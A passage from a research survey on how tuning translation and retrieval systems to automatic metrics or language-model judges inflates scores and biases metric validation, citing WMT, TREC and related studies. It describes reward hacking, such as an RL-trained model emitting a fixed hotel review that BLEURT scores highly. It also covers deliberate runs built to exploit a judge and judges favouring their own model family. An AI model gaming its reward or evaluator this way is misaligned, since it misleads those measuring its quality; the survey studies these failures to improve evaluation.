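| Second metric with opposite errors | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Choosing by an imperfect metric can therefore both improve the translations and inflate their scores. The second metric's score shows the true gain only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the errors are opposite, its score can fall while quality rises. Quality never falls in the model, which is too optimistic, because some real metrics give higher scores for faults and choosing by them can lower quality.

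### Choosing the training data by a metric

For their experiment on indirect interference, Pombal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They chose the examples either at random or by highest score on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX, using versions that need no reference translation. The selections for the three metrics were almost entirely different. The table gives results for English to Chinese.

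| Training examples | chrF | BLEU | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.36 | 21.70 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| Chosen by CometKiwi | 26.57 | 26.16 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| Chosen by xCOMET | 26.13 | 24.16 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| Chosen by MetricX | 24.04 | 23.07 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each of the three metrics gives its best score to the model trained on the data that metric selected. Pombal and colleagues interpret this as interference, and warn against evaluating with a single metric even if it influenced the model only indirectly. They also note that scores on nearly all the metrics, including BLEU, improve with filtered data, so part of the gain is probably real.

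Their results for the other three language directions weaken the case for interference. In all three, CometKiwi again scores its own model highest, but xCOMET and MetricX also score the CometKiwi model above their own. From German to English, both score their own model below the one trained on random examples (79.51 against 80.22 for xCOMET, and 7.34 against 5.94 for MetricX, where lower is better). The CometKiwi model may score well because CometKiwi selected the best training data. Without human ratings of these models, nobody can tell how much of the CometKiwi model's advantage comes from inflated scores.

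### Choosing the output by a metric

Direct interference had a clearer effect. Pombal and colleagues had Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, produce 20 candidates per sentence, and applied MBR decoding with four metrics. The baseline is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at every step. The results are again for English to Chinese.

| Output chosen by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
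|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.34 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.32 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.35 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.17 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.18 |

Choosing translations by COMET score raises COMET by 1.16 points and lowers chrF by 3.48. CometKiwi and MetricX also improve, while BLEU falls. A researcher would therefore report a clear improvement using only neural metrics, but a clear decline using only overlap metrics. For systems not tuned to COMET, a gain of more than one point normally means that people prefer the better-scoring system over 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high when translations are chosen by COMET.

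Language-model judges have the same problem. For Chinese-to-English translation, Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, an open model built to rate text, to select the outputs. The average Prometheus 2 rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

To see where the disagreement comes from, they compared scores sentence by sentence. When they replaced the 7B model with a version ten times larger and used greedy decoding for both, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they kept the 7B model and used COMET to select its translations, the two metrics agreed for about 63%. Disagreement was only somewhat more common, but in nearly every disagreement COMET now rose while chrF fell. This happened for roughly a third of all sentences. Sentences whose chrF score stayed the same gained almost two COMET points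 on average.

COMET can give a high score to a good paraphrase that shares few characters with the reference, so a COMET gain without a chrF gain does not by itself show inflation. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at human ratings from a 2024 competition, where an entry based on the larger Tower model used MBR decoding with COMET. They compared that entry and GPT-4 each with four systems that had not used COMET. For the same lead in human ratings, Tower had a larger COMET lead than GPT-4. This supports inflation, although Tower and GPT-4 differ in more than the use of COMET.

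A different neural metric is not an independent check. Selecting translations with BLEURT shifted the relation between COMET and chrF in the same direction as selecting with COMET, but by less. The two neural metrics correlate at 0.75 across individual translations, probably because they were trained on similar ratings and have similar architectures. This is easy to miss in the English-to-Chinese averages, where selecting with either metric slightly lowers the score on the other. In the other three translation directions, it raises the other score.

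### What people think of the chosen translations

BLEU can fall while translations get better. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) used BLEURT to choose among 1,000 candidate German translations of each English sentence. They compared the chosen translations with those from beam search, which looks for the most probable translation. Professional translators marked the errors, with most minor errors counting one point and major errors five.

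| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | Error points per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translator | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

BLEU fell by almost nine points, yet the translators found significantly fewer errors. BLEU also scored the human translation below the beam search output, so it measured quality poorly on this test. The chosen translations used less predictable wording, which matches a reference less often. They correspond to the last row of the model above, in which the second metric's errors go in the opposite direction from the first's.

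BLEURT still gave inflated scores to the translations it was used to select. Like the translators, it scored the human translation above the beam-search output, but it scored the selected translations even higher, although they had four times as many error points as the human translation.

The improvement also depended on the system and the method. With a smaller translation model, MBR decoding raised BLEURT from 69.7 to 70.5, but translators' ratings fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. Freitag and colleagues also tried reranking the large model's candidates with COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference. Ratings fell from 4.47 to 4.05 with the 2020 version and to 3.44 with the 2021 version. Some of the translations COMET-QE picked were unrelated to the source. MBR decoding is less likely to pick such translations, because an unrelated candidate resembles few of the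 others.

In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) found a similar contrast between reranking and MBR decoding. People rated translations from one to five, and experts counted errors by severity. The results for English to Russian were as follows.

| Output chosen by | COMET | Human rating | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.536 | 3.62 | 49 |
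| Reranking with COMET-QE | 0.621 | 3.25 | 80 |
| MBR with COMET | 0.624 | 3.66 | 40 |
| Weighted reranking, then MBR with COMET | 0.674 | 3.72 | 45 |

The weighted reranking in the last row combines four metrics with the translation model's probability, using weights set by Och's method to maximise COMET. The methods in the second and third rows raised COMET by nearly the same amount, but one made the translations markedly worse and the other left them about as good as before. The size of a COMET gain therefore does not reliably predict whether people will see an improvement.

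Later results with a stronger system were less favourable to MBR decoding. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, took 128 candidates per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, chose among them with various metrics, and had people mark errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing by a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and in four cases it was significantly worse. Raters found the translations worse overall when they were chosen by the reference-free version of MetricX, for instance, but the largest xCOMET model's score rose from 82.3 to 84.4 and the largest CometKiwi model's from 76.8 to 78.3. Neither model belongs to the MetricX family, so evaluating with a different family of metrics did not remove the inflation.

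In one Chinese example, a seller says that an item has not been shipped yet, but choosing by either MetricX or xCOMET gave a translation in which the seller has none in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that earlier gains came mainly from better fluency. Gemini's translations are already fluent, so choosing by one metric brings little benefit and still reduces accuracy. Choosing by several metrics at once did improve on greedy decoding.

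Large gains are still possible with other systems. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) used CometKiwi to pick the best of 1,024 candidates from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. For English to Japanese, human ratings of the 7B model's translations rose from 44.7 to 67.4 out of 100, and those of the 72B model from 69.4 to 74.6. The ratings cover only 50 passages per model, but they rose for all five models. Across the six language pairs with plentiful training data, BLEU and a variant of chrF stopped rising at 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly.

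For Icelandic, a language with much less training data, BLEU and chrF fell sharply for all but the largest model, while every neural metric kept rising. This time the overlap metrics were right, because many of the chosen translations mixed in words from other languages, such as Chinese, and the neural metrics did not penalise this. When the two kinds of metric disagree about a tuned system, someone has to read the translations to find out which is wrong.

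### Metrics as training rewards

Training a system on a metric can distort its outputs more than using the metric to choose among candidates, because the system can learn to produce text it would otherwise rarely produce. Yan, Wang and colleagues (*BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, 2023) trained translation models to make candidates with higher metric scores more probable. From English to German, training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15% and reduced BLEU to zero. The model had learned to output a review praising a hotel's location and staff, regardless of the source text. Two nearly identical versions of this review made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the review 0.83 even when the reference was "May the sunshine always be with you."

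Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review partly to the training data, which contained many similar reviews. Other neural metrics detected this collapse easily, and COMET's score became strongly negative. A related metric can therefore detect a gross failure even if it misses subtler inflation. Training on COMET had a milder effect, raising COMET by 13% and lowering BLEU by 15%. Metrics built on the same pretrained language model also tended to rise and fall together during training, as COMET and UniTE did.

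Developers have recently used stronger metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several translations and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) needed a reward that works without references to train models for languages with few translations. They found that xCOMET gave 97.9 out of 100 to a Korean translation when the task was to translate into Chinese. MetricX scored a Chinese translation with an invented clause at the end better than the three other flawed outputs in their example. Training on such rewards amplified these faults, and for some language pairs the model learned to repeat the source sentence.

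Liu and colleagues therefore added checks on the language of the output and on whether its words correspond to those of the source. MetricX scores improved with this combined reward, but MetricX was part of the reward. BLEU and a Gemini judge, which were not, provide better evidence of a real gain. Average BLEU rose from 17.3 to 19.5 for one of the models, and the Gemini judge's average score rose from 57 to 67.

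*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that BLEU fell rapidly when the reward consisted only of COMET or CometKiwi. Freitag and colleagues' result is a reason not to treat that fall as proof that the translations got worse. The model also began to write vague paraphrases and copy words from the source, which is stronger evidence of a decline in quality. When the reward combined BLEU and COMET, both scores rose, which *Translation with Thought* takes as confirmation that the translations were accurate. But a system trained on two metrics can be expected to improve on both, so their agreement is not independent evidence of accuracy.

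Tan and colleagues reproduced a method that trains Qwen2.5 models on a version of CometKiwi. BLEU for English to Chinese fell by about 7.5 points for both the 3B and the 7B model. Scores on xCOMET and MetricX got worse for the 3B model and much better for the 7B model, so the fall in BLEU did not indicate how these other scores would change.

Language-model judges are now also used as rewards in training. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a translation model trained on a language model's scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness. A pool of systems that includes such models is no longer a neutral test of a language-model judge, particularly one that uses similar criteria.

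### From inflated scores to biased validation

Inflation affects a metric's validation only if it changes how the metric orders the systems in the pool. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that neural metrics stop ranking systems reliably once the systems optimise them, and their data allow a rough check of this. They rated translations from beam search and four tuned versions on each of four test sets, which gives 40 pairs to compare. COMET's order matches the human ratings for 30 of these pairs, and BLEU's for 31. COMET matches human ratings considerably better than BLEU on ordinary systems, so it seems to have lost its advantage here. On all four test sets, COMET scored reranking with COMET-QE above beam search, while people rated the reranked translations below those from beam search.

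Many of the differences in human ratings are tiny, so the counts of 30 and 31 are only approximate, but they suggest how tuning could bias a validation against a metric. Researchers who tested COMET on this pool would underestimate how well it ranks systems not tuned to it. COMET fails here because the systems exploit a fault in it unevenly, which also lowered the correlation in the three-feature model.

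Kovacs and colleagues asked whether other metrics, whose choices people had not rated, would have chosen better translations. They calculated each metric's correlation with the human ratings, but people had rated only the translations that some method had already selected. They call these translations "a biased sample, as they are the results of MBR/QE decoding" (QE, quality estimation, is their term for reranking without references). A metric may agree with people more or less on the selected translations than on all 128 candidates. The researchers could not measure this difference because nobody had rated the other candidates.

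The human ratings in these experiments establish that tuning inflates metric scores, and those of Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a metric becomes less valid when systems are tuned to it. But none of the experiments measures validation bias, which is the main gap in this evidence. Measuring it would require validating the same metrics on both ordinary and tuned outputs of the same systems, with the same judges. Pombal and colleagues likewise say that progress depends on more human ratings of systems under interference.

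The closest evidence for the bias that most worries Choshen and Abend, in which a pool hides a metric's fault, concerns mistranslated numbers. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used different metrics to choose among 100 candidates per sentence for translation between English and German, then checked the numbers in the chosen translations against the source.

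| Metric that made the choice | Numbers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

All four metrics chose from the same candidates, so COMET's higher rates come from the metric, not the translation model. COMET also picked more translations with misspelled or altered names. In one example, it chose a translation in which a musician left a band in 1980 instead of 1970, although most candidates had the right year.

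Ordinary beam-search output contained fewer such errors than any of the MBR output, so Amrhein and Sennrich point out that COMET's weakness may do less harm when COMET is used to evaluate beam-search systems. A validation on those systems would therefore be unlikely to reveal the weakness, because the systems hardly differ in how often they get numbers wrong. This is an inference, since the study has no human ratings from which to calculate how much the correlation would change.

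A test designed to detect this fault had also missed it. In 2021, the organisers of a competition for metrics checked whether COMET scored a correct human translation above a copy with altered numbers, and it mostly did. But the two versions differed only in their numbers. Real candidate translations differ in many ways at once, and a wrong number lowered COMET's score so little that slightly better wording elsewhere could make up for it.

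## Retrieval experiments with a language-model judge inside the systems

Search researchers have validated one metric on both ordinary and tuned outputs of the same systems, a comparison that is missing for translation. This takes little extra work in search because people rate passages individually, so the old ratings still apply if a system only reorders its results.

### How UMBRELA replaces human ratings

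In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection and passes the best passages to a language model, which writes an answer to the user's question. TREC, a long-running series of search competitions organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, added a track for RAG systems in 2024. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) analysed the search part of the track. Systems received 301 questions from Bing's search logs and returned a ranked list of 100 passages for each, from a collection of more than 113 million. Nineteen teams submitted 77 sets of results, known as runs.

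The organisers pooled the top 20 passages from every run. Grades for each passage ranged from 0 (unrelated to the question) to 3 (dedicated to the question and containing at least part of an answer). TREC's assessors graded the pools for 27 questions entirely by hand, and UMBRELA, a language-model judge, graded the pools for all 301. UMBRELA gives GPT-4o the question, the passage and definitions of the four grades, and GPT-4o returns a grade. *UMBRELA* (2024) presents the tool as an open-source reproduction of the method used at Bing.

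The usual score for a run is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). It adds up the grades of the returned passages, with less weight for those further down the list, and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order. In a common version, the passage at rank *i* contributes its grade divided by log₂(*i* + 1). If a run returns three passages with grades 3, 0 and 2, the total is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order (3, 2, 0) would give 4.26, so NDCG is 0.94.

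### The dispute over TREC 2024

On the 27 questions graded by both UMBRELA and human assessors, the two sets of grades agreed closely on the ranking of runs. Kendall's *τ* was 0.89 for NDCG over the first 20 passages and 0.94 over the first 100. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA can replace human assessors for ranking systems in competitions like TREC. For single questions, *τ* averaged only 0.55, so the close agreement depends on averaging over many questions.

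Clarke and Dietz disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). They first pointed out that very weak runs raise *τ*, as bad systems do in translation. When they dropped the 15 lowest-ranked runs, *τ* was about 0.84 for the remaining 60, and it was 0.51 for the best 20. The run that UMBRELA ranked first came fifth in the assessors' ranking. Some of this mismatch comes from the range restriction also seen in translation and summarisation, and they acknowledge that, with 27 questions, some may be noise.

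Their main objection was that few of the runs contained anything like UMBRELA. TREC allows any automatic method of ranking, so a developer could grade passages with UMBRELA and sort them by grade. To demonstrate the risk, they entered a run designed to exploit the judge. They merged the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them with a different prompt from UMBRELA's, and then had a language model compare the top-graded passages in pairs. The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under the assessors' grades.

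A second run from the same team reranked the organisers' baseline using a language model's relevance grades. Reranking raised the baseline from seventh to third place by UMBRELA's grades and from ninth to fourth by the assessors' grades. A judge inside a system can therefore bring a real improvement that the official judge measures about correctly.

### Reranking every run with the judge

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) tested what would happen if every team used UMBRELA. They sorted the passages in each of the 60 best runs by UMBRELA's official grade, keeping the original order for ties. Then they scored the new lists twice, once with UMBRELA's grades and once with the assessors'. Clarke and Dietz describe the same test and add results for smaller groups of top runs.

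| Agreement between UMBRELA and assessors | Original runs | Reranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| *τ* among the top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs ordered differently, top 60 | 8% | 18% |
| *τ* among the top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| *τ* among the top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Sixty runs form 1,770 pairs, so the number of disagreements rose from about 140 to more than 300. Among the top 20 runs, the fall from 0.51 to 0.44 amounts to only about seven more disagreements in 190 pairs, which could easily be noise. The judge was already poor at ordering the best runs before anyone tuned systems to it.

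Reranking also improved the runs' scores under the assessors' grades. Dietz and colleagues therefore recommend that developers adopt the method, but they consider it invalid to evaluate the resulting systems with UMBRELA. These conclusions are compatible because UMBRELA's grades contain useful information about relevance, but a system that sorts by them has already used that information. The remaining differences between reranked runs in the assessors' grades come largely from what UMBRELA misjudges or misses.

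UMBRELA gave its top grade to an average of 33 passages per question across the 27 questions, so a reranked run can fill its first 20 places with such passages and get a perfect score from UMBRELA. But the assessors agreed with the top grade for only 263 of these passages and graded another 384 one level lower. Two runs with perfect UMBRELA scores can therefore differ in quality.

After reranking, twelve runs had an NDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human assessors' grades. Dietz and colleagues attribute the gap to circularity. Some of it probably comes from leniency, since UMBRELA gives higher grades than people do even to passages from ordinary runs. In a different experiment, described below, a lenient judge scored plain keyword search 0.2 points higher than assessors did, without any tuning. The gap of about 0.25 therefore does not by itself show how much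 tuning inflated the scores.

The fall in *τ* from 0.84 to 0.63 is better evidence, because the questions, the assessors and the judge stayed the same. It shows that the judge became a less valid metric when systems were tuned to it. Validation on the original runs would therefore have poorly predicted the judge's performance on later ones, which is the bias that Choshen and Abend describe.

However, sorting every run by the same grades also makes the runs more alike, and agreement tends to fall when systems are close in quality. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop in UMBRELA's *τ* is due to the system and the evaluation sharing a judge. Researchers could separate the two effects by reranking all the runs with an equally good but unrelated model and checking how far UMBRELA's *τ* falls.

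The test is also an extreme case. The reranker used the same grades that later scored the runs, so it reproduced all of UMBRELA's mistakes. A reranker with a different model or prompt would reproduce only some of them, as in the model of two related metrics for translation. The official grades also cover only passages that at least one run had placed in its top 20, so sorting by them may use information about competitors' results that a real developer would not have. And the test applied the judge to every run at once, whereas only some developers in a real competition would use it.

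### Validation on older systems

Dietz and colleagues also criticise researchers for validating judges on runs from past competitions, a problem that older metrics share. The systems that produced those runs rarely used language-model judges, and newer systems are likely to use them more. A judge that runs on an outdated model may also fail to detect when a system is better than that model.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports UMBRELA's agreement with assessors on the runs from five earlier TREC competitions. With runs ranked by mean average precision, which rewards placing all the relevant passages high, *τ* fell every year, from 0.946 for 2019 to 0.849 for 2023. One would expect this if language-model judges work less well on newer systems. But a measure based only on the position of the first relevant passage shows no such trend (0.832 for 2019 and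 0.844 for 2023), and the questions and the passage collection also changed over the period.

### Do judges favour rankers that use language models?

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) compared three kinds of ranking on the 2019 and 2020 TREC questions. The first was BM25, a standard keyword search. The second came from seven rankers that used language models to reorder BM25's top 100 passages. The third was a set of six artificial rankings based on the assessors' grades, one in perfect order and five with deliberate errors. The table shows NDCG for some of the rankings on the 2019 questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge.

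| Ranking | By assessors' grades | By Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Perfect order | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Perfect order with first and last passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

In both years, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored all seven language-model rankers above the perfect order. Balog and colleagues call this the first direct evidence that language-model judges are biased towards language-model rankers.

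The bias is hard to measure with these rankings because the artificial ones have an advantage under the assessors' NDCG. They sort passages by the same grades that this NDCG uses, just as the reranked TREC runs sorted passages by UMBRELA's grades. If an assessor graded a passage wrongly, the "perfect" order repeats the mistake and scores higher for it. The reversal therefore reflects both the judge's errors and the assessors'.

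The experiment shows how a validation depends on which systems are included. Across all 14 rankings, *τ* between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the assessors was 0.08 for 2019 and 0.14 for 2020. Among the six artificial rankings it was 0.60 and 0.87. Among BM25 and the seven language-model rankers it was 0.86 and 0.79, calculated from the published scores. A researcher who tested only those eight ordinary systems would consider the judge reliable.

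Meng and colleagues turned eight reranking models from three families (monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1) into judges, and had each one score BM25 and all eight rerankers, including itself. The judges tended to score their own reranker highest and others of the same family next. For example, the smaller RankLLaMA judge put the smaller RankLLaMA reranker first and the larger one second, while the larger judge reversed that order.

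The monoT5 judges also scored Rank1 far below the RankLLaMA systems, and the RankLLaMA judges scored it far below the monoT5 systems, in some cases close to BM25. The assessors' grades also put Rank1 below both families, but by much less. On the 2019 questions, mean average precision by those grades was 0.402 for the smallest Rank1 model, 0.430 for the smallest monoT5 and 0.248 for BM25. These grades may understate Rank1's quality, because it returned many passages that no assessor had graded. The difference seems to be partly real but exaggerated by the judges.

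The same judges do well in an ordinary validation. On the 37 runs from 2019, the smaller RankLLaMA judge agreed with the assessors at *τ* = 0.889. That agreement does not reveal any bias in how the judge scores systems from its own family.

### Preference for answers from the same model family

When systems write answers instead of ranking passages, a judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Dietz and colleagues call this effect narcissism and attribute it to a language model's tendency to give high ratings to text that the model would have been likely to produce. Text from other models of the same family, which have similar training, would then get higher ratings too.

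A model may give its own answers higher marks because they are better, not because it is biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own answer with a separate "gold" judgment of that answer's quality, and counts only the difference as bias. *Play Favorites* (2025), which also controls for quality, finds that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and that GPT and Claude judges favoured answers from other models in their family. Some weaker Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

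In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers to each. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Even the models whose answers were among the weakest did this. Neither the order of presentation nor knowing which model had written which answer explained the difference.

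In other studies the effect is smaller or inconsistent. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that large Gemma and LLaMA judges preferred outputs from smaller models of their own family more often than other judges did, by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points respectively, while large Qwen judges preferred their family's outputs less often than other judges did, by 2.8 points.

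*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) is closer to retrieval. It planted false statements in the source passages given to a model, then had judges check the answers against the original passages. When an answer avoided the planted error, a judge from the same model that wrote it flagged it 4.3 percentage points less often than the other judges did. Since those answers avoided the error, some of the other judges' flags were probably false alarms, and the more lenient judge may have been right.

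Balog and colleagues found no bias toward machine-written text in a language model's relevance grades for search. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 4,000 passages and Gemini 1.5 Pro grade both versions. If anything, the rewritten passages received slightly lower grades. A relevance grade depends mainly on whether a passage answers the question, so style may affect it less than it affects a comparison of whole answers.

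In a validation, this preference works like any other fault in a metric. It usually lowers the judge's measured agreement with people if only some systems in the pool share the judge's family, and it stays hidden if all of them use the same model as the judge. A judge validated on the second kind of pool could underrate the first competitor from another family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows that family preference can remain even when judges don't score their own outputs.

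### Generated answers and knowledge of the evaluation

RAG competitions often score a system's answer by the facts it contains. Assessors write a list of "nuggets", short questions with their correct answers, and a judge checks which nuggets the system's answer covers. Keeping the list secret during the competition should protect against tuning to the judge.

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, tested how much a system could gain by knowing parts of such an evaluation. They used 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC task, with documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets per request without using a language model. The judge, Auto-ARGUE, used Llama 3.3 70B to check each sentence of a report for nuggets and to verify that the cited document supported the sentence.

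Dietz and colleagues' system, Crucible, similarly generates its own nuggets from the documents it finds, extracts sentences that answer them, and assembles the sentences into a report. They then gave it two kinds of inside knowledge.

First, Crucible ran the judge's prompts on its candidate sentences and discarded those that failed. Filtering by citation raised the share of supported citations by 18 to 20%, as measured by the judge. Filtering for nuggets made reports denser in nuggets but usually reduced the number they covered, since the filter only removes sentences. Second, Crucible received the assessors' nuggets in place of its own, which raised the share of nuggets covered by 44 to 59%. With both the judge's prompts and the assessors' nuggets, Crucible scored 0.97 to 0.99 on nugget coverage, nugget density, sentence relevance and citation support.

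A system given the exact list of nuggets should score almost perfectly. The practical concern is that systems may predict much of the list without seeing it. In some competitions, language models generate the nuggets and people only edit them, so a system built on similar models may generate many of the same ones. Dietz and colleagues give an example in which Crucible predicted a nugget that an assessor had written entirely by hand, but they did not measure how much of a full list a system can predict.

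The experiment also has almost no human ratings of the reports. The research team compared one report from the basic version with one from the fully informed version, both on the same request, and disagreed about which had more relevant facts. One member found the citations in the informed version more faithful. The near-perfect scores left the judge no room to distinguish good reports from better ones, and with so few human ratings, it is unclear how much of the increase was real.

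Early results from TREC 2025 allow a comparison between the judge and human assessors. In one track, where Auto-ARGUE did the scoring, filtering by citation raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and different versions of the system scored almost the same, from 0.97 to 0.99. In another track, where human assessors checked the citations, the team's versions scored from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks used different questions and documents, so this is not a direct test, but the assessors found large differences in citation support between versions and the judge found almost none.

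Standard validations of judges on RAG systems still give good results. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) cites a *τ* of around 0.8 for judging citation support in TREC 2024, and between 0.727 and 0.901 for nuggets. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) replaced UMBRELA's single model with several, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. Assessors graded passages for 22 questions, and the ranking of the 46 search runs based on their grades again agreed closely with the ranking based on the models' grades.

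The same ten runs ranked highest under both sets of grades, but in a different order. According to the published scores, 11 of the 45 pairs among them are reversed, which gives a *τ* of 0.51, about the same as for the top 20 in 2024. The assessors' scores for the ten runs are within 0.07 of one another, so some of the reversals are probably noise.

By then, language models had begun to serve both as parts of the systems and as judges. The organisers' baseline reranked passages with one version of Qwen3 32B, and another version was among the judges. The overlap brought no visible advantage, since the baseline came seventh by both sets of grades. But the Qwen judge was only one of several, and the baseline did not sort passages by the grades later used to score it. Some teams have since built judging into their systems. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) lists "ensemble judging" in its title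 as a component of the system.

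## What translation competitions show: automatic ranking, human ranking and selection

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds the main annual translation competition. In 2024 and 2025 its organisers first ranked the entries with automatic metrics and later collected human ratings. Comparing the two rankings shows how metrics score systems that many teams tuned in their own ways. The evidence is observational, but it covers dozens of systems and many languages. Researchers also use the competition's human ratings to validate new metrics, so the organisers' choice of systems for people to rate can affect that validation.

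### Unbabel-Tower70B in 2024

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Unbabel-Tower70B, a language model from the translation company Unbabel, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair. In the human evaluation it won 8 of the 11 pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, won 9. Systems can share a win if their ratings are too close to separate. The organisers think COMET probably caused the difference between the two rankings, because they say it was used both in their automatic ranking and in Tower's MBR decoding.

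This explanation is not quite accurate, because the 2024 automatic ranking averaged CometKiwi and MetricX, and only CometKiwi is related to COMET. Tower may still have gained on both, since Pombal and colleagues found that choosing translations by COMET also improves their MetricX scores. Tower was also strong in its own right, as its eight wins show, so the inflation was fairly mild.

### How AutoRank combines five metrics

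For 2025 the organisers used more metrics, partly to make the ranking harder to exploit. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, AutoRank. It combines two language-model judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A, both using the GEMBA-ESA prompt), two trained metrics that use a reference (MetricX and XCOMET), and CometKiwi.

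Let *x* be a system's average score on one metric. The first step puts the metrics on a common scale:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{\text{highest score} - \text{25th percentile}}$$

The median, highest score and percentile are those of all systems for that language pair. Leaving the lowest quarter out of the denominator prevents a few terrible systems from squeezing the others together. The organisers then average *z* over the metrics, giving each equal weight, and convert the average *z̄* to a scale from 1 (best) to *N* (worst), where *N* is the number of systems:

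$$\text{AutoRank} = 1 + (N-1)\,\frac{\bar z_{\max} - \bar z}{\bar z_{\max} - \bar z_{\min}}$$

Despite its name, AutoRank is a score, not a position. In English to Egyptian Arabic, for example, the system in 15th place had an AutoRank of 8.3.

The organisers included the judges to reduce the bias towards systems that rerank their outputs. This worked in some cases. Laniqo, a system that used MBR decoding and reranking with a reference-free metric, had the second-highest XCOMET score of the 19 machine systems that people rated for English to Czech. The GPT-4.1 judge gave it the lowest score of the 19, and people ranked it 17th. But Kocmi and colleagues note that some participants had used GEMBA-ESA itself as a training reward, which could have inflated their systems' scores on the component meant to correct for tuning.

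### Shy-hunyuan-MT and Gemini in 2025

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, ranked first by AutoRank, which combines five automatic metrics, in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated. Its human ratings were considerably lower than those of the top systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group by human rating for 14 pairs. The organisers suspect that the difference comes from Shy's training, which used GEMBA, with DeepSeek V3 as the judge, and a larger version of XCOMET as rewards. Three of AutoRank's five metrics are closely related to these rewards.

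The table gives results for three language pairs. Places are based on average human rating and count the human translation as an entry. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the share of machine-system pairs, excluding ties, that AutoRank puts in the same order as people do.

| English to | Shy: AutoRank | Shy: human rating | Gemini: AutoRank | Gemini: human rating | Same order |
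|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 (5th) | 1.8 | 77.6 (2nd) | 91% |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 (8th) | 2.5 | 85.8 (2nd) | 74% |
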